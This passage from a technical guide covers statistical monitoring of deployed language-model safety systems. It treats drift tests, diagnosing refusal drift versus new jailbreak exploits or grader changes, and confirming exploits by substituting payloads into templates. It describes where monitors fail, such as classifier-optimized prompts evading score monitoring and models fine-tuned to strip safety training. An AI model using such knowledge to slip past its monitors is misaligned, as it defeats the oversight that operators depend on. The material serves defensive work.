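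The drawback is that the test responds slowly to changes that come late. If the rate rises to 1.5% on the first day, the wealth typically reaches 20 in about six days. After 30 normal days, the wealth has shrunk to less than a millionth of a dollar, and recovering takes about a month. The cumulative sum avoids this delay because it can't fall below zero. With the unrounded *k* of 6.2, it is otherwise the logarithm of the same wealth, apart from a constant factor. However, the floor at zero also removes the lifetime guarantee.

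A reasonable compromise is to start a new bet every month. Each has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the operator should expect at most 0.6 false alarms a year. Leong ran 50 overlapping bets on safety classifier scores, starting a new one with each score. The false alarm rate was at most 1% for all four classifiers tested, but Leong could not prove a limit for streams longer than 50 scores. The method was also much worse than a simpler test at detecting a change that affected less than half of the traffic for two of the classifiers.

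Li compared two ways of detecting a change in a grader that repeatedly scored a fixed set of human-labeled items. When Li replaced the grader's underlying model with another version, a betting test detected the change in all 60 runs. A Page–Hinkley detector, which is closely related to the cumulative sum and was calibrated to avoid false alarms, detected it only 8% of the time. This is one comparison on small changes in score, so an operator should try both methods on its own past data.

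The guarantee also depends on knowing the normal rate. In Leong's simulations of 500 scores each, a betting test gave false alarms in 0% to 0.8% of unchanged streams when it used the true average, and in 1.0% to 4.5% when it used an estimate from 500 earlier scores. Natural drift in the rate is a more serious problem, because the test will eventually treat harmless drift as a change.

### An auditing test with a tolerance for small changes

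Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used betting to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Call the old model's score *b* and the new model's *b*′. The betting score for the prompt is

*S* = (1 + *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b*′)) / *e*^ε,

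where *φ* is a small neural network. The test trains it on earlier prompts to give higher values to the old model's scores than to the new model's. Its output stays between −½ and ½, so *S* can't be negative. The test multiplies the wealth by *S* after each prompt and raises an alarm at 20.

If the two models behave alike, *φ*(*b*) and *φ*(*b*′) are equal on average, so the bets make no money. Unlike with the simpler bet, the operator doesn't have to specify the change in advance. The network learns whichever difference in scores is most profitable, which could be a few very toxic answers or a slight rise in the scores of all answers.

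The constant ε is a tolerance for small changes. Dividing by *e*^ε reduces the return on every bet, so the wealth grows only if the difference between the models is larger than ε. Richter and colleagues suggest setting ε by comparison with a change that the operator already accepts. In one test, they set it to 0.0038, the distance they measured between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings.

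To test detection without any tolerance, the team fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for more heavily altered ones. False alarms stayed below 5% when the team compared each original model with itself.

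The team then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of apparently harmless tasks. All five versions became more toxic on average, and at low tolerances the test detected every one. The most toxic version was trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes. It was more toxic than a model that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less, which the team included for reference. In two settings, 3 of 24 tests gave an alarm for a difference within the tolerance. This is more than the intended 5%, but with so few tests it could be chance.

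The test suits an operator that can still run the old model, which a business using another company's model often can't. Richter and colleagues also say that it isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor triggered only by a particular phrase. The test may also miss a new exploit, since ordinary prompts would rarely contain it.

### Comparing distributions of classifier scores

All of these tests need labels, or at least a score for each answer. A cheaper approach is to watch the scores that a safety classifier already gives to live requests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares recent scores with older ones:

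*D* = max over *x* of |*F*_recent(*x*) − *F*_reference(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.5 but only 88% of recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.07. The statistic responds to any change in the distribution, including a change in its spread that leaves the average the same.

Leong tested this on four classifiers. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks from public collections. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. To set the alarm limit, Leong ran 50 streams without a change, recorded the highest value of *D* in each and took the 97th percentile of those values.

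In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching unchanged stream. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 requests after the change. The other 106 runs all failed because of false alarms, not missed changes. False alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

These shifts were artificial, with traffic switching all at once from entirely harmless prompts to the new, mostly harmful set. Leong acknowledges that the study measured detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a classifier becoming less accurate. When Leong simulated a weaker change, the KS monitor detected at least 80% of cases only once the new prompts made up 20% of traffic. A cumulative sum reached the same detection rate at 4%, though it took about 930 requests.

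Attacks make up 0.1% of the invented service's traffic. If they doubled, *D* would change by at most about 0.001. With *n* recent scores, a single comparison at the 5% level can detect a difference of about 1.36/√*n*, so the operator would need about 1.8 million requests, or nearly two days of all traffic, to detect this change. Counting high scores is far more sensitive. If 900 of the extra 1,000 daily attacks scored in the top 1%, the daily count of scores in that range would rise from 10,000 to 10,900, or about nine standard deviations. But if that count normally varies by 5% from day to day, the same rise is less than two standard deviations.

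Harmless variety in prompts also sets off the KS monitor. When Leong replaced the uniform test prompts with a mixture that included ordinary chat, code and creative writing, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the limit on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. For the cumulative sum, false alarms rose to 100% in one run of the experiment and hardly changed in another run of the same experiment.

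Score monitoring has a more basic weakness against attacks on the classifier itself, because a successful attack gets low scores and so looks like harmless traffic. Leong streamed 22 prompts optimized to get low scores from one of the classifiers, and that classifier's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

### Estimating errors without labels

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) proposes a signal that should be harder to fool. A probe uses the safety classifier's internal activations to estimate the chance that the classifier's verdict is wrong under the operator's own policy. A cumulative sum then tracks how often that chance is unusually high. "Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate sums, so the operator can tell whether the classifier is missing more harm or blocking more harmless requests. The operator needs labels to train the probe but not to monitor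 with it.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated ten campaigns, each using a category of harm absent from the probe's training data. Each campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 requests. The monitor detected every campaign in all ten repetitions. At the time of detection, the campaign made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. The monitor gave false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without a campaign.

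The KS statistic on ordinary classifier scores also detected every campaign, at a median attack share of 13.4%, with no false alarms in 90 runs. The new signal was slightly faster but much less specific, and a fair comparison would need the same false alarm rate for both. In the invented service, an attack share of 11.5% would mean 115,000 requests a day, over a hundred times its usual number of attacks. Both methods can detect a flood of a new kind of request, but nobody has shown that they can detect a typical exploit early.

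### Baselines and natural variation

The right limit for live traffic depends on how much the violation rate varies when nothing is wrong. In OpenAI's replay study, the median category varied more during one model's time in service than between models. The reverse was true above the 75th percentile, so the most extreme changes tended to come with a new model. Williams and colleagues left out weeks with less than half the usual number of samples, a sensible precaution because noise in a small sample can look like a sudden change.

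If the rate naturally varies by a fraction *c* of its average, the variance of a count with average *μ* is roughly

*μ* + (*c* × *μ*)².

Suppose a weekly sample contains 100 violations on average. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of 10 and an upper limit of 130. If the true rate also varies by 20% from week to week, the standard deviation is 22 and the limit should be 167. Labelling four times as many responses would barely help, because nearly all the remaining variation would come from changes in the true rate, a problem the panel doesn't have.

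Some of the variation is regular. Suppose the invented service's rate is 18.4 per 100,000 on weekdays, when many people use it for work, and 24 at weekends. The weekly average is 20, but a cumulative sum based on that average would climb every weekend. The operator can compare each day with the same day in the previous eight weeks, or compare whole weeks, which is simpler but slower to detect a change. School terms and public holidays need similar comparisons, but there may be only one earlier example to use.

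The baseline can also adapt too quickly. An operator who always compares this week with the previous four will miss a slow rise. A rate that grows by 2% a week nearly triples in a year but is never more than about 5% above the recent average. A baseline frozen at launch would reveal this rise, but would also trigger alarms for every lasting but harmless change in how people use the service. It is best to keep both baselines and reset the frozen one only after someone has explained and accepted the change.

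### Many categories and a budget for false alarms

An operator usually monitors more than one violation rate. Suppose it tracks 20 categories of violation, each with its own panel of 500 prompts and an alarm that triggers at 12 or more violations. If each category averages one false alarm every 192 days, the operator will get one about every ten days across all 20.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. To get one false alarm in roughly 200 days across all 20 categories, each category can have only one in about 4,000 days. On the control chart, this raises the limit from 12 to 15, and the average delay in detecting a doubling grows from 3 days to 12. A rise to 1.5% would take over three months to detect. With a cumulative sum, the operator can raise *h* from 10 to 18, and the delay is then about 5 days for a doubling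 and 12 for a rise to 1.5%. The advantage of cumulative sums therefore grows substantially with the number of categories.

Combining all the categories in one test would avoid the Bonferroni correction but could hide a change in one of them. Li simulated a mild fall in quality that affected only one topic. A test on the combined scores never detected it at any of three sampling rates, but separate tests for each topic, with the correction, did.

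The number of false alarms that an operator can tolerate depends on how often real changes happen. In hourly checks of 189 commercial endpoints, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recorded an average of 0.9 changes per endpoint per year, with provider averages ranging from 0 to 2.2. A business that relies on one such endpoint and uses the limit of 12 would get about two false alarms for every real change, even if it detected every change. Staff who usually find nothing wrong may stop looking carefully. An operator that updates its own service every week can tolerate more false alarms, because more of its alarms will be real.

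An operator can save staff time at little cost by rerunning the panel automatically before alerting anyone. Suppose the operator lowers the limit to 10, reruns the panel the same day whenever the count reaches it, and alerts a person only if the second run also reaches 10. On an unchanged system, the first run triggers a rerun about once a month, but both runs reach 10 only about once in 1,000 days. The average delay in detecting a doubling is 3.4 days, almost the same as with a single limit of 12, which gives five times as many false alarms. The calculation assumes that the two runs are independent, so the second should use different servers. The average delay for a rise to 1.5% is 20 days, so the operator should also keep a cumulative sum running.

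## Telling refusal drift from a new exploit

Suppose an alarm goes off because the invented service's measured violation rate has doubled, from 20 to 40 per 100,000. The system may be refusing less, more people may be attacking it, someone may have found a new exploit, or the grader may have changed. The operator needs to know the cause before choosing a remedy.

### Shares and failure rates

The operator can sort requests into types and write the violation rate as

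*v* = *w*₁ × *r*₁ + *w*₂ × *r*₂ + …,

where *w* is a type's share of traffic and *r* is its failure rate, the share of its requests that produce violations. In the invented service, direct harmful requests are 1% of traffic and fail 1% of the time. Known exploits are 0.1% of traffic and fail 10% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that nothing else fails. Four different changes then give the same total:

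| Violations per 100,000 | Direct harmful requests | Known exploits | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 10 (1% × 1%) | 10 (0.1% × 10%) | 0 | 20 |
| **A. Refusal drift** | 20 (1% × 2%) | 20 (0.1% × 20%) | 0 | 40 |
| **B. More attackers** | 10 (1% × 1%) | 30 (0.3% × 10%) | 0 | 40 |
| **C. New exploit** | 10 (1% × 1%) | 10 (0.1% × 10%) | 20 (0.025% × 80%) | 40 |
| **D. Changed grader** | 10 (1% × 1%) | 10 (0.1% × 10%) | 20 (not real) | 40 |

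In D, the grader wrongly flags an additional 18 harmless responses per 100,000, and the usual correction for its sensitivity turns these into 20 apparent violations.

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting such a change into its parts. Demographers use it to ask, for example, how much of the difference between two death rates comes from differences in age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give a version that amounts to

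*v*′ − *v* = Σ (*w*′ − *w*) × (*r* + *r*′)/2 + Σ (*r*′ − *r*) × (*w* + *w*′)/2,

where the primes mark values after the change. The first sum is the effect of changed shares, and the second is the effect of changed failure rates. In A all 20 extra violations fall in the second sum, and in B they all fall in the first.

Shares and failure rates can also change together. If known exploits tripled and their success rate doubled, they would cause 60 violations per 100,000 instead of 10. The formula attributes 30 of the extra 50 to shares and 20 to failure rates. Kitagawa's three-part version attributes 20 to shares, 10 to failure rates and 20 to the combination of the two. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* leaves out the third part to make the results easier to interpret. An operator deciding whether to undo an update should keep the third part, because undoing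 the update would remove both the 10 from failure rates and the 20 from the combination.

The split is arithmetic and doesn't identify a mechanism, as *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease* warns when using it to compare deaths among women and men. Shares can change even if users behave as before. During Anthropic's infrastructure failures in 2025, a bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change then raised the share of misrouted requests from about 0.8% to a peak of 16%. An operator who sorted requests by server would have seen the shares shift, although the fault was entirely in the system.

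The formula needs an earlier failure rate for every type, but C, the new cluster, has none because nobody sent such requests before. If last week's system would also have failed on 80% of them, all 20 extra violations come from the change in shares. If it would have refused them all, the formula attributes 10 to shares and 10 to failure rates. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) avoids the problem by comparing failure rates only on inputs common to both periods and attributing the rest of the difference to changed inputs. But this would attribute an exploit to changed inputs even if it worked only because of an update. To find the missing failure rate, the operator has to run the new requests through the old system.

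Request types also have to be narrow enough. If the operator's software files a new cluster of attacks under ordinary requests, their failure rate seems to rise, and the new exploit looks like refusal drift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that looks for a subgroup in which performance changed a lot, then tests whether changes in particular variables could explain it. The method flags an explanation as potentially important when the test fails to reject it. With only a few violations, the test can reject almost no explanations, so an operator should treat the flagged ones as leads to investigate.

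### Checking the grader first

Ruling out D first makes sense because the other checks depend on the grader's labels. When the operator relabels its stored sample of old responses with the current grader, flags in D rise from 118 to 136 per 100,000.

A new grader can also hide a real rise in violations. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) kept four sets of 900 responses fixed and varied only the grader. On one set, Llama 3.1 8B labeled no responses as complying with the harmful request, yet it agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of the set because most responses were clear refusals. An operator who switched to this grader could see measured violations fall to zero during an attack.

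A newer grader is not always stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of three open-weight models scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different and specific justification for each.

Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new version with about 200 calls to decide how to handle it. If all the scores have moved together, the operator can recalibrate. If the ranking has changed, the operator has to rescore the old items. If most items now get the same score, the operator should not use the new version. The test works well for large changes in a scoring scale, but it would miss D, because 18 extra flags per 100,000 is about 0.04 in 200 calls.

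Li automates the decision about whether the grader or the system has changed by repeatedly scoring a fixed set of human-labelled items. The fixed items and the live ones have separate alarms. The software attributes the change to the grader if the fixed items' alarm goes off first or soon enough after the live one, and to the system otherwise. Li tested this with a stricter grading prompt, which also lowered the live scores. When the software allowed up to 300 steps after the live alarm for the fixed items' alarm to go off, it was right in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset.

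The operator has to rescore the fixed items often enough for an alarm from them to arrive in time. If the grader and the system both change, the software is designed to report only the change in the grader. A verdict of "system" doesn't distinguish between A, B and C, because a change in users' requests can move the live scores as much as a change in the model.

### What the fixed panel can rule out

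In A, the success rate of the panel's exploit prompts rises from 10% to 20%, or from 120 to 240 violations in 1,200 answers. A single run is enough to detect this. In B and C, the panel's results stay the same.

D usually leaves the panel's success rate unchanged too, since 18 extra flags per 100,000 is less than one flag in the panel's 2,200 answers. But if the new grader counts partial answers as violations, the success rate could jump, because attacks probably produce far more partial answers than ordinary requests do. The operator should relabel some of the panel's old answers before concluding that the system has weakened. As Kaplan notes, a grader's errors largely cancel when the same grader labels the answers from before and after a change, unless the grader can't detect any of that change.

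Kaplan also recommends that a finding of "no change" include an upper limit on the change the test could have missed. If two runs of the panel's exploit prompts give the same result, the real success rate could still have risen by about 2.4 percentage points, or two standard errors. For known exploits in live traffic, that rise would add 2.4 violations per 100,000. An unchanged panel result therefore rules out a general weakening of refusals large enough to explain the alarm, but a smaller weakening could still have contributed.

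Refusal rates alone are a poor guide to whether drift is harmful. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer default refusals than older releases, while newer Pixtral models gave only slightly fewer. A fall in refusals can mean that a model gives more forbidden answers, or that it wrongly refuses fewer harmless requests. If the system answers more of the panel's harmless look-alikes and still refuses the harmful prompts, the update is an improvement.

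### Replaying both weeks' prompts through both systems

If neither the grader nor the panel explains the alarm, the operator can draw random prompts from last week and this week and run both sets through last week's system and this week's. All four combinations need fresh answers and the same version of the grader. Live answers can't stand in for any of them, because the replay setup itself can change the rate, as it did for GPT-5.2's harassment rate. With last week's grader, the operator should expect these violation rates per 100,000:

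| | Last week's prompts, last week's system | Last week's prompts, this week's system | This week's prompts, last week's system | This week's prompts, this week's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Refusal drift** | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| **B. More attackers** | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| **C. New exploit** | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| **D. Changed grader** | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The rate depends only on the system in A, and only on the prompts in B and C. When Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4, a change in conversations alone altered some rates by a factor of up to about 2.5, so users can double a rate even if the system stays the same.

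B and C give identical results, so the operator has to look at the requests to tell them apart. In B, requests carrying known exploits rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a day. Software that recognizes these exploits would show the rise on the first day, without any labeled responses. In C, the known types stay at their usual levels, and the extra violations come from prompts that resemble one another. A random sample of 100,000 responses would contain about 25 from this new cluster, 20 of them violations. The operator should also search for the five that weren't violations, because the violations alone would make the method appear to work every time. Even with all 25, the 95% interval for the model's failure rate runs from 59% to 93%. The operator would need further tests to prove that the cluster is an exploit.

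Small counts are a problem for the replay too. With 100,000 prompts in each combination, the operator compares about 20 violations with about 40. The difference has a standard error of √60, or about 8, so the operator would detect the doubling about three times in four. Observed counts of exactly 20 and 40 would still be compatible with a rise by a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4. With 5,000 prompts in each combination, the expected counts would be 1 and 2, too few to detect the doubling reliably.

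Starting with the prompts behind the violations requires far fewer answers. Suppose the operator takes 20 of this week's violations that involved a known or suspected exploit and runs each prompt 20 times on both systems. That takes 800 answers instead of 400,000. In A, about 80 of the 400 answers from this week's system would be violations, compared with 40 from last week's. In B, each system would produce about 40 violations. In C, if the 20 prompts come from the new cluster, each would produce about 320.

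This shortcut makes the new model look worse than it is, because the operator has picked prompts on which it failed. In the earlier replay of 500,000 requests, the old model failed on 100 requests in all, but on only 40 of the 130 that the new model failed. The operator should also rerun the prompts behind last week's violations. If those now fail less often by a similar amount, the update has mostly changed which prompts fail.

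### When an update exposes the system to an old attack

Some alarms have two causes at once, because an update can make the system vulnerable to a prompt it used to refuse. Suppose 250 requests a day this week use such an exploit, which never worked on last week's system but works 80% of the time on this week's. The violation rate again rises from 20 to 40 per 100,000.

If attackers were already sending the new exploit's prompts last week, replaying that week's traffic gives exactly the same result as refusal drift. The main way to tell them apart is the panel of test attacks, because its success rate stays flat under a new exploit unless the panel includes that exploit. The extra violations from a new exploit also come from one cluster of prompts instead of being spread across all types of harmful request.

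If attackers found the exploit only after the update, the rate is 40 for this week's prompts on this week's system and 20 for the other three combinations. The combined effect is 40 − 20 − 20 + 20, or 20. With 100,000 prompts in each combination, its standard error is √(20 + 20 + 20 + 40), or 10, so the operator would detect it only about half the time. Rerunning the prompts behind the violations is far more sensitive, since about 320 of 400 answers would be violations on one system and none on the other. Whether this is called refusal drift or a new exploit doesn't matter, since either undoing the update or adding a filter that recognizes the attacks would stop them.

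*JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates mostly fell with newer releases. But a new release can also be less robust than the one before it. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated attacker used matched attacks on three models. Robustness improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but Fable 5.1 lost most of the gain. Each model was also weakest against a different kind of request, which is a good reason to keep exploits in the panel after they stop working.

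Replay can exaggerate an update's role. Attackers adjust their wording to whichever system is in service, so this week's prompts are tailored to this week's system. Last week's system might refuse them but comply with a slightly different wording. C would then look like the mixed case, and the operator would overestimate how much undoing the update would help. Before rolling back, the operator should have its own testers check whether the old version also resists the exploit in other wordings.

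### Models whose version the operator cannot see

A business that rents a model may not know that the provider has changed it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with a benchmark's August results for the same model name. The model displayed about ten times as many negative behaviors as positive ones in August, and roughly the reverse in October. GPT-4o's results were about the same both times, so a difference in testing is less likely to explain the reversal.

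Even a model version with a fixed date in its name may not be stable. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment in May and June 2026 with a dated version of GPT-4o as an evaluator. Its main measure averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June repetitions. The study concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the software that read the evaluator's answers.

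*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, published in December 2025, has much broader evidence, from hourly checks of 189 endpoints. Some providers return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which show how strongly the model favored each one. In each check, the researchers sent the letter "x" and requested one token in reply. These log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the average over 24 hourly samples with the average over the next 24. They recorded a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and also large in absolute terms.

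The 37 suspected changes occurred on 29 endpoints from seven of the 10 providers. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had none. No provider confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked about some early cases in June and July 2025, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

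Because the threshold was strict, most of these changes were probably real, but they may not have mattered. In one case, the reply tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attributed to a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new serving software.

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the others, Chauvin and colleagues developed a test that uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size. The rate was about 2.4 changes per endpoint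 per year, compared with 0.9 in the log-probability study, but it is based on only eight changes, and the endpoints were among the cheapest on the market. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year.

Both tests use only the first token of the reply to a very short prompt, so a provider could loosen its output filter without changing either result.

If the model has open weights, the renter can substitute for last week's system by keeping a copy on its own machines or running the panel through a second provider. If results change at only one provider, the cause is probably in that provider's service. With a closed model, the renter has to rely on answers it stored earlier. Garcia-Lorite and Merino caution that rare outcomes may never appear in such a baseline.

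### A decision table

Relabelling old responses and running the panel take less than a day, so they should come first. The replay results below assume that last week's grader labels every answer.

| Cause | Old responses, relabelled | Fixed panel | Replayed rate is higher with | Source of the extra violations | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Refusal drift** | No change | Rises | This week's system | All types of harmful request | Undo the update |
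| **B. More attackers** | No change | No change | This week's prompts | Known exploits, at their usual success rate | Act against the accounts involved |
| **C. New exploit** | No change | No change | This week's prompts | One unfamiliar cluster | Confirm the exploit and block it |
| **D. Changed grader** | More flags | Usually no change | Neither | Harmless responses | Restore the old grader and correct the figures |
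| **Update exposes the system to an attack** | No change | No change, unless it includes the attack | This week's system, or only this week's system and prompts together | One cluster that last week's system refuses | Undo the update, then block the exploit |

More than one row can apply. If the panel's exploit success rate rises from 10% to 13%, refusal drift has occurred, but drift on known exploits accounts for only about 3 of the 20 extra violations per 100,000. The operator should keep looking for the cause of the rest.

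### When the evidence cannot decide

If the old version is gone, the operator can still recognize A from the panel's history but may not be able to tell C from the mixed case. The operator can sometimes use the logs to distinguish the two. If three people sent the new exploit before the update and the system refused all three, the update is almost certainly responsible, because an exploit with an 80% success rate would fail three times in a row only 0.8% of the time. If nobody sent it before the update, the operator can't tell from the logs. Operators can avoid this problem by keeping each retired version available for a few weeks.

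The operator can't relabel or replay conversations without their text. During its 2025 failures, Anthropic found that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify and reproduce the bugs. The operator can still use counts by type, version numbers and the panel. It can also check for D without customer data by running the model on 100,000 prompts from a public collection such as WildChat, storing the answers and relabelling them after an alarm. For C, the operator would know that the extra violations don't match any known exploit, but not what they have in common.

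Changing several things at once can also make a comparison meaningless. In an earlier edition of the MLCommons benchmark, exploits raised the share of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.6 in the current edition. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and graders all differ. An operator who replaces the model and the grader on the same day has the same problem. Operators should leave some days between the two changes or run both the old and new graders for a while.

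Often there are too few violations to tell the two causes apart. If the operator labels 5,000 random responses a day, doubling the violation rate would raise the weekly count from about 7 to about 14. In A, about 7 of the 14 would involve known exploits, and in B about 10 or 11. These counts vary by about 2 by chance, so many results would fit either cause.

If the old version still exists, the operator can send a random half of users back to it for a day, so that both versions receive the same mix of attacks. Suppose the operator labels 2,500 responses from the top-scoring 1% of requests in each half. If the update caused the rise, the operator should find about 45 violations with the old version and 90 with the new one, a difference of almost four standard errors. If the two halves have similar rates, undoing the update will not help. The test works only if the classifier gives high scores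 to the requests behind the rise, so a new exploit that it doesn't recognize could go undetected in both halves.

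## Confirming a new exploit and updating the defences

Replay may show that the extra violations come from one unfamiliar cluster of prompts, but the operator still has to find out whether the cluster contains a reusable exploit. If it does, blocking only the prompts seen so far will do little to stop further attacks.

### Finding the cluster

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor looks for new threats in the traffic behind its safety classifier. Software computes an embedding for each conversation and measures its average distance from the 10 most similar examples in the classifier's training data. It keeps the conversation if this distance is above the 99th percentile for the training examples. The software then groups similar conversations and sends a group to analysts once it has 30 members. The analysts decide whether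 the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in use or noise.

Suppose a new exploit appears in 250 of the invented service's requests each day. If the software scores all traffic, the group could reach 30 members in about three hours. If it scores only a random sample of 5,000 requests a day, reaching 30 would take 24 days.

Sangfor uses this signal to find new harmful subjects. Ming and colleagues consider new exploits too varied to detect reliably this way, so analysts collect them from customers, research papers, forums and their own attack exercises. Embeddings depend heavily on a prompt's subject, so prompts that share an exploit but carry different payloads may end up in different groups. Removing the payloads from confirmed violations and comparing what is left can help.

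Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test whether a series of attack prompts comes from a method the operator already knows. For each known method *k*, their software calculates *p*ₖ, roughly the share of that method's reference prompts that are at least as unusual as the new one. It then averages over the last 10 prompts and takes the lowest result across the known methods:

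*C* = minₖ (1/10) Σ −log *p*ₖ.

*C* is high only when no known method explains the prompts well, so a switch from one familiar attack to another should rarely cause a lasting rise. The software raises an alarm when *C* stays above a limit for three prompts in a row. It detected 46% of unseen methods, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole series detected 65%. Adding either version to an existing detector increased the share of otherwise successful attacks that were caught by 7 to 10 percentage points. But these series contained only attacks, and after an alarm the software sends every later prompt for stricter review. An operator could do this for one suspicious account, but not for all traffic.

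### Testing whether the exploit works for other requests

*JailbreaksOverTime* describes a method called active monitoring, which identifies exploits by their effects instead of their wording. The software keeps only the requests whose responses a moderation tool labels harmful. A language model then splits each prompt into its payload and a template, which is the prompt with a placeholder where the payload was. In the study, GPT-4o-mini did this with 95% accuracy. The software then puts each of ten known harmful payloads into the template and sends each completed prompt to a model.

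Each payload is a request for a different kind of harm. The researchers chose payloads that their test models refused when asked directly but answered inside well-known exploits. The score is the number of different kinds of harm in the ten answers, and a score of five or more counts as an exploit.

| Prompt | Usual answers to the ten payloads | Kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak template** | Mostly refusals | 0 to 4 |
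| **Single-purpose prompt** | The original forbidden answer every time | 1 |
| **General exploit** | A harmful answer to most payloads | 5 to 10 |

Counting harmful answers instead of kinds of harm would give a single-purpose prompt the full score of ten if the model ignored each new payload and answered the original request every time. This can happen when most of the prompt is about the original request. In the crime-novel example, the publisher could replace the murderer's name with other things its policy forbids, such as an author's home address or a chapter from an unpublished book. The prompt is a general exploit if the assistant's letters reveal several of these, but it works only for that book if every letter still names the same murderer.

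The cutoff of five can miss an exploit that works only some of the time. If each payload succeeds independently, an exploit that works 80% of the time reaches five in 99% of tests, but one that works 30% of the time does so in only 15%. The operator can try each payload five times and count it as a success if any try works. The weaker exploit then reaches five in more than 99% of tests. A direct request that succeeds 1% of the time would still almost never reach five, so false alarms stay rare.

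In the study, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the attacks that produced harmful answers, at a false positive rate of 1%. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, but that figure includes many that failed or carried a harmless payload. If every response in the invented service were tested, this false positive rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day. The actual number should be much lower, because the grader passes on only about 1,180 responses a day. Testing each of these with ten payloads would take 11,800 extra answers, or about 1.2% of the service's output.

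Some false positives arose because the test model, Mistral-7B, sometimes answered harmful requests that contained no exploit. The operator should therefore also send the ten payloads without the exploit, for comparison. The operator should also run the test on its production system, from a test account, because an exploit may work on Mistral-7B but not on the production system, or vice versa.

Active monitoring was much better than a trained detector at finding unfamiliar attacks. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from two automated methods that were absent from the researchers' data, while the detector caught 10% and 14%. Most of active monitoring's misses came from the step that separates the payload, which failed when part of the prompt was nonsense. People should therefore check the template by hand before dismissing a cluster.

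An exploit with a low score can still work throughout one area of misuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls an exploit universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one such area. In tests of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attackers had to get detailed answers to all eight target questions, and none succeeded in over 1,700 hours. An exploit that got answers to every question about one type of weapon could count as universal under the leaderboard's definition but score only 1 in active monitoring. The operator should therefore also try eight or ten different payloads from the category where the violations occurred.

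### Judging severity before a dispute

How quickly the operator should respond depends on what the exploit gives an attacker, which people may disagree about under pressure. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the US government restricted access to the model when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem. The two sides disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Comparison with weaker models is a relevant test of severity, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

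Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. It combines scores for how far the exploit takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many distinct tasks it works on, how much effort an attack requires and how easily others can find the technique. If the exploit adds nothing to existing tools, the level is 0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it, which makes it harder to downplay a serious finding. For the most severe class, Anthropic plans to start deploying temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

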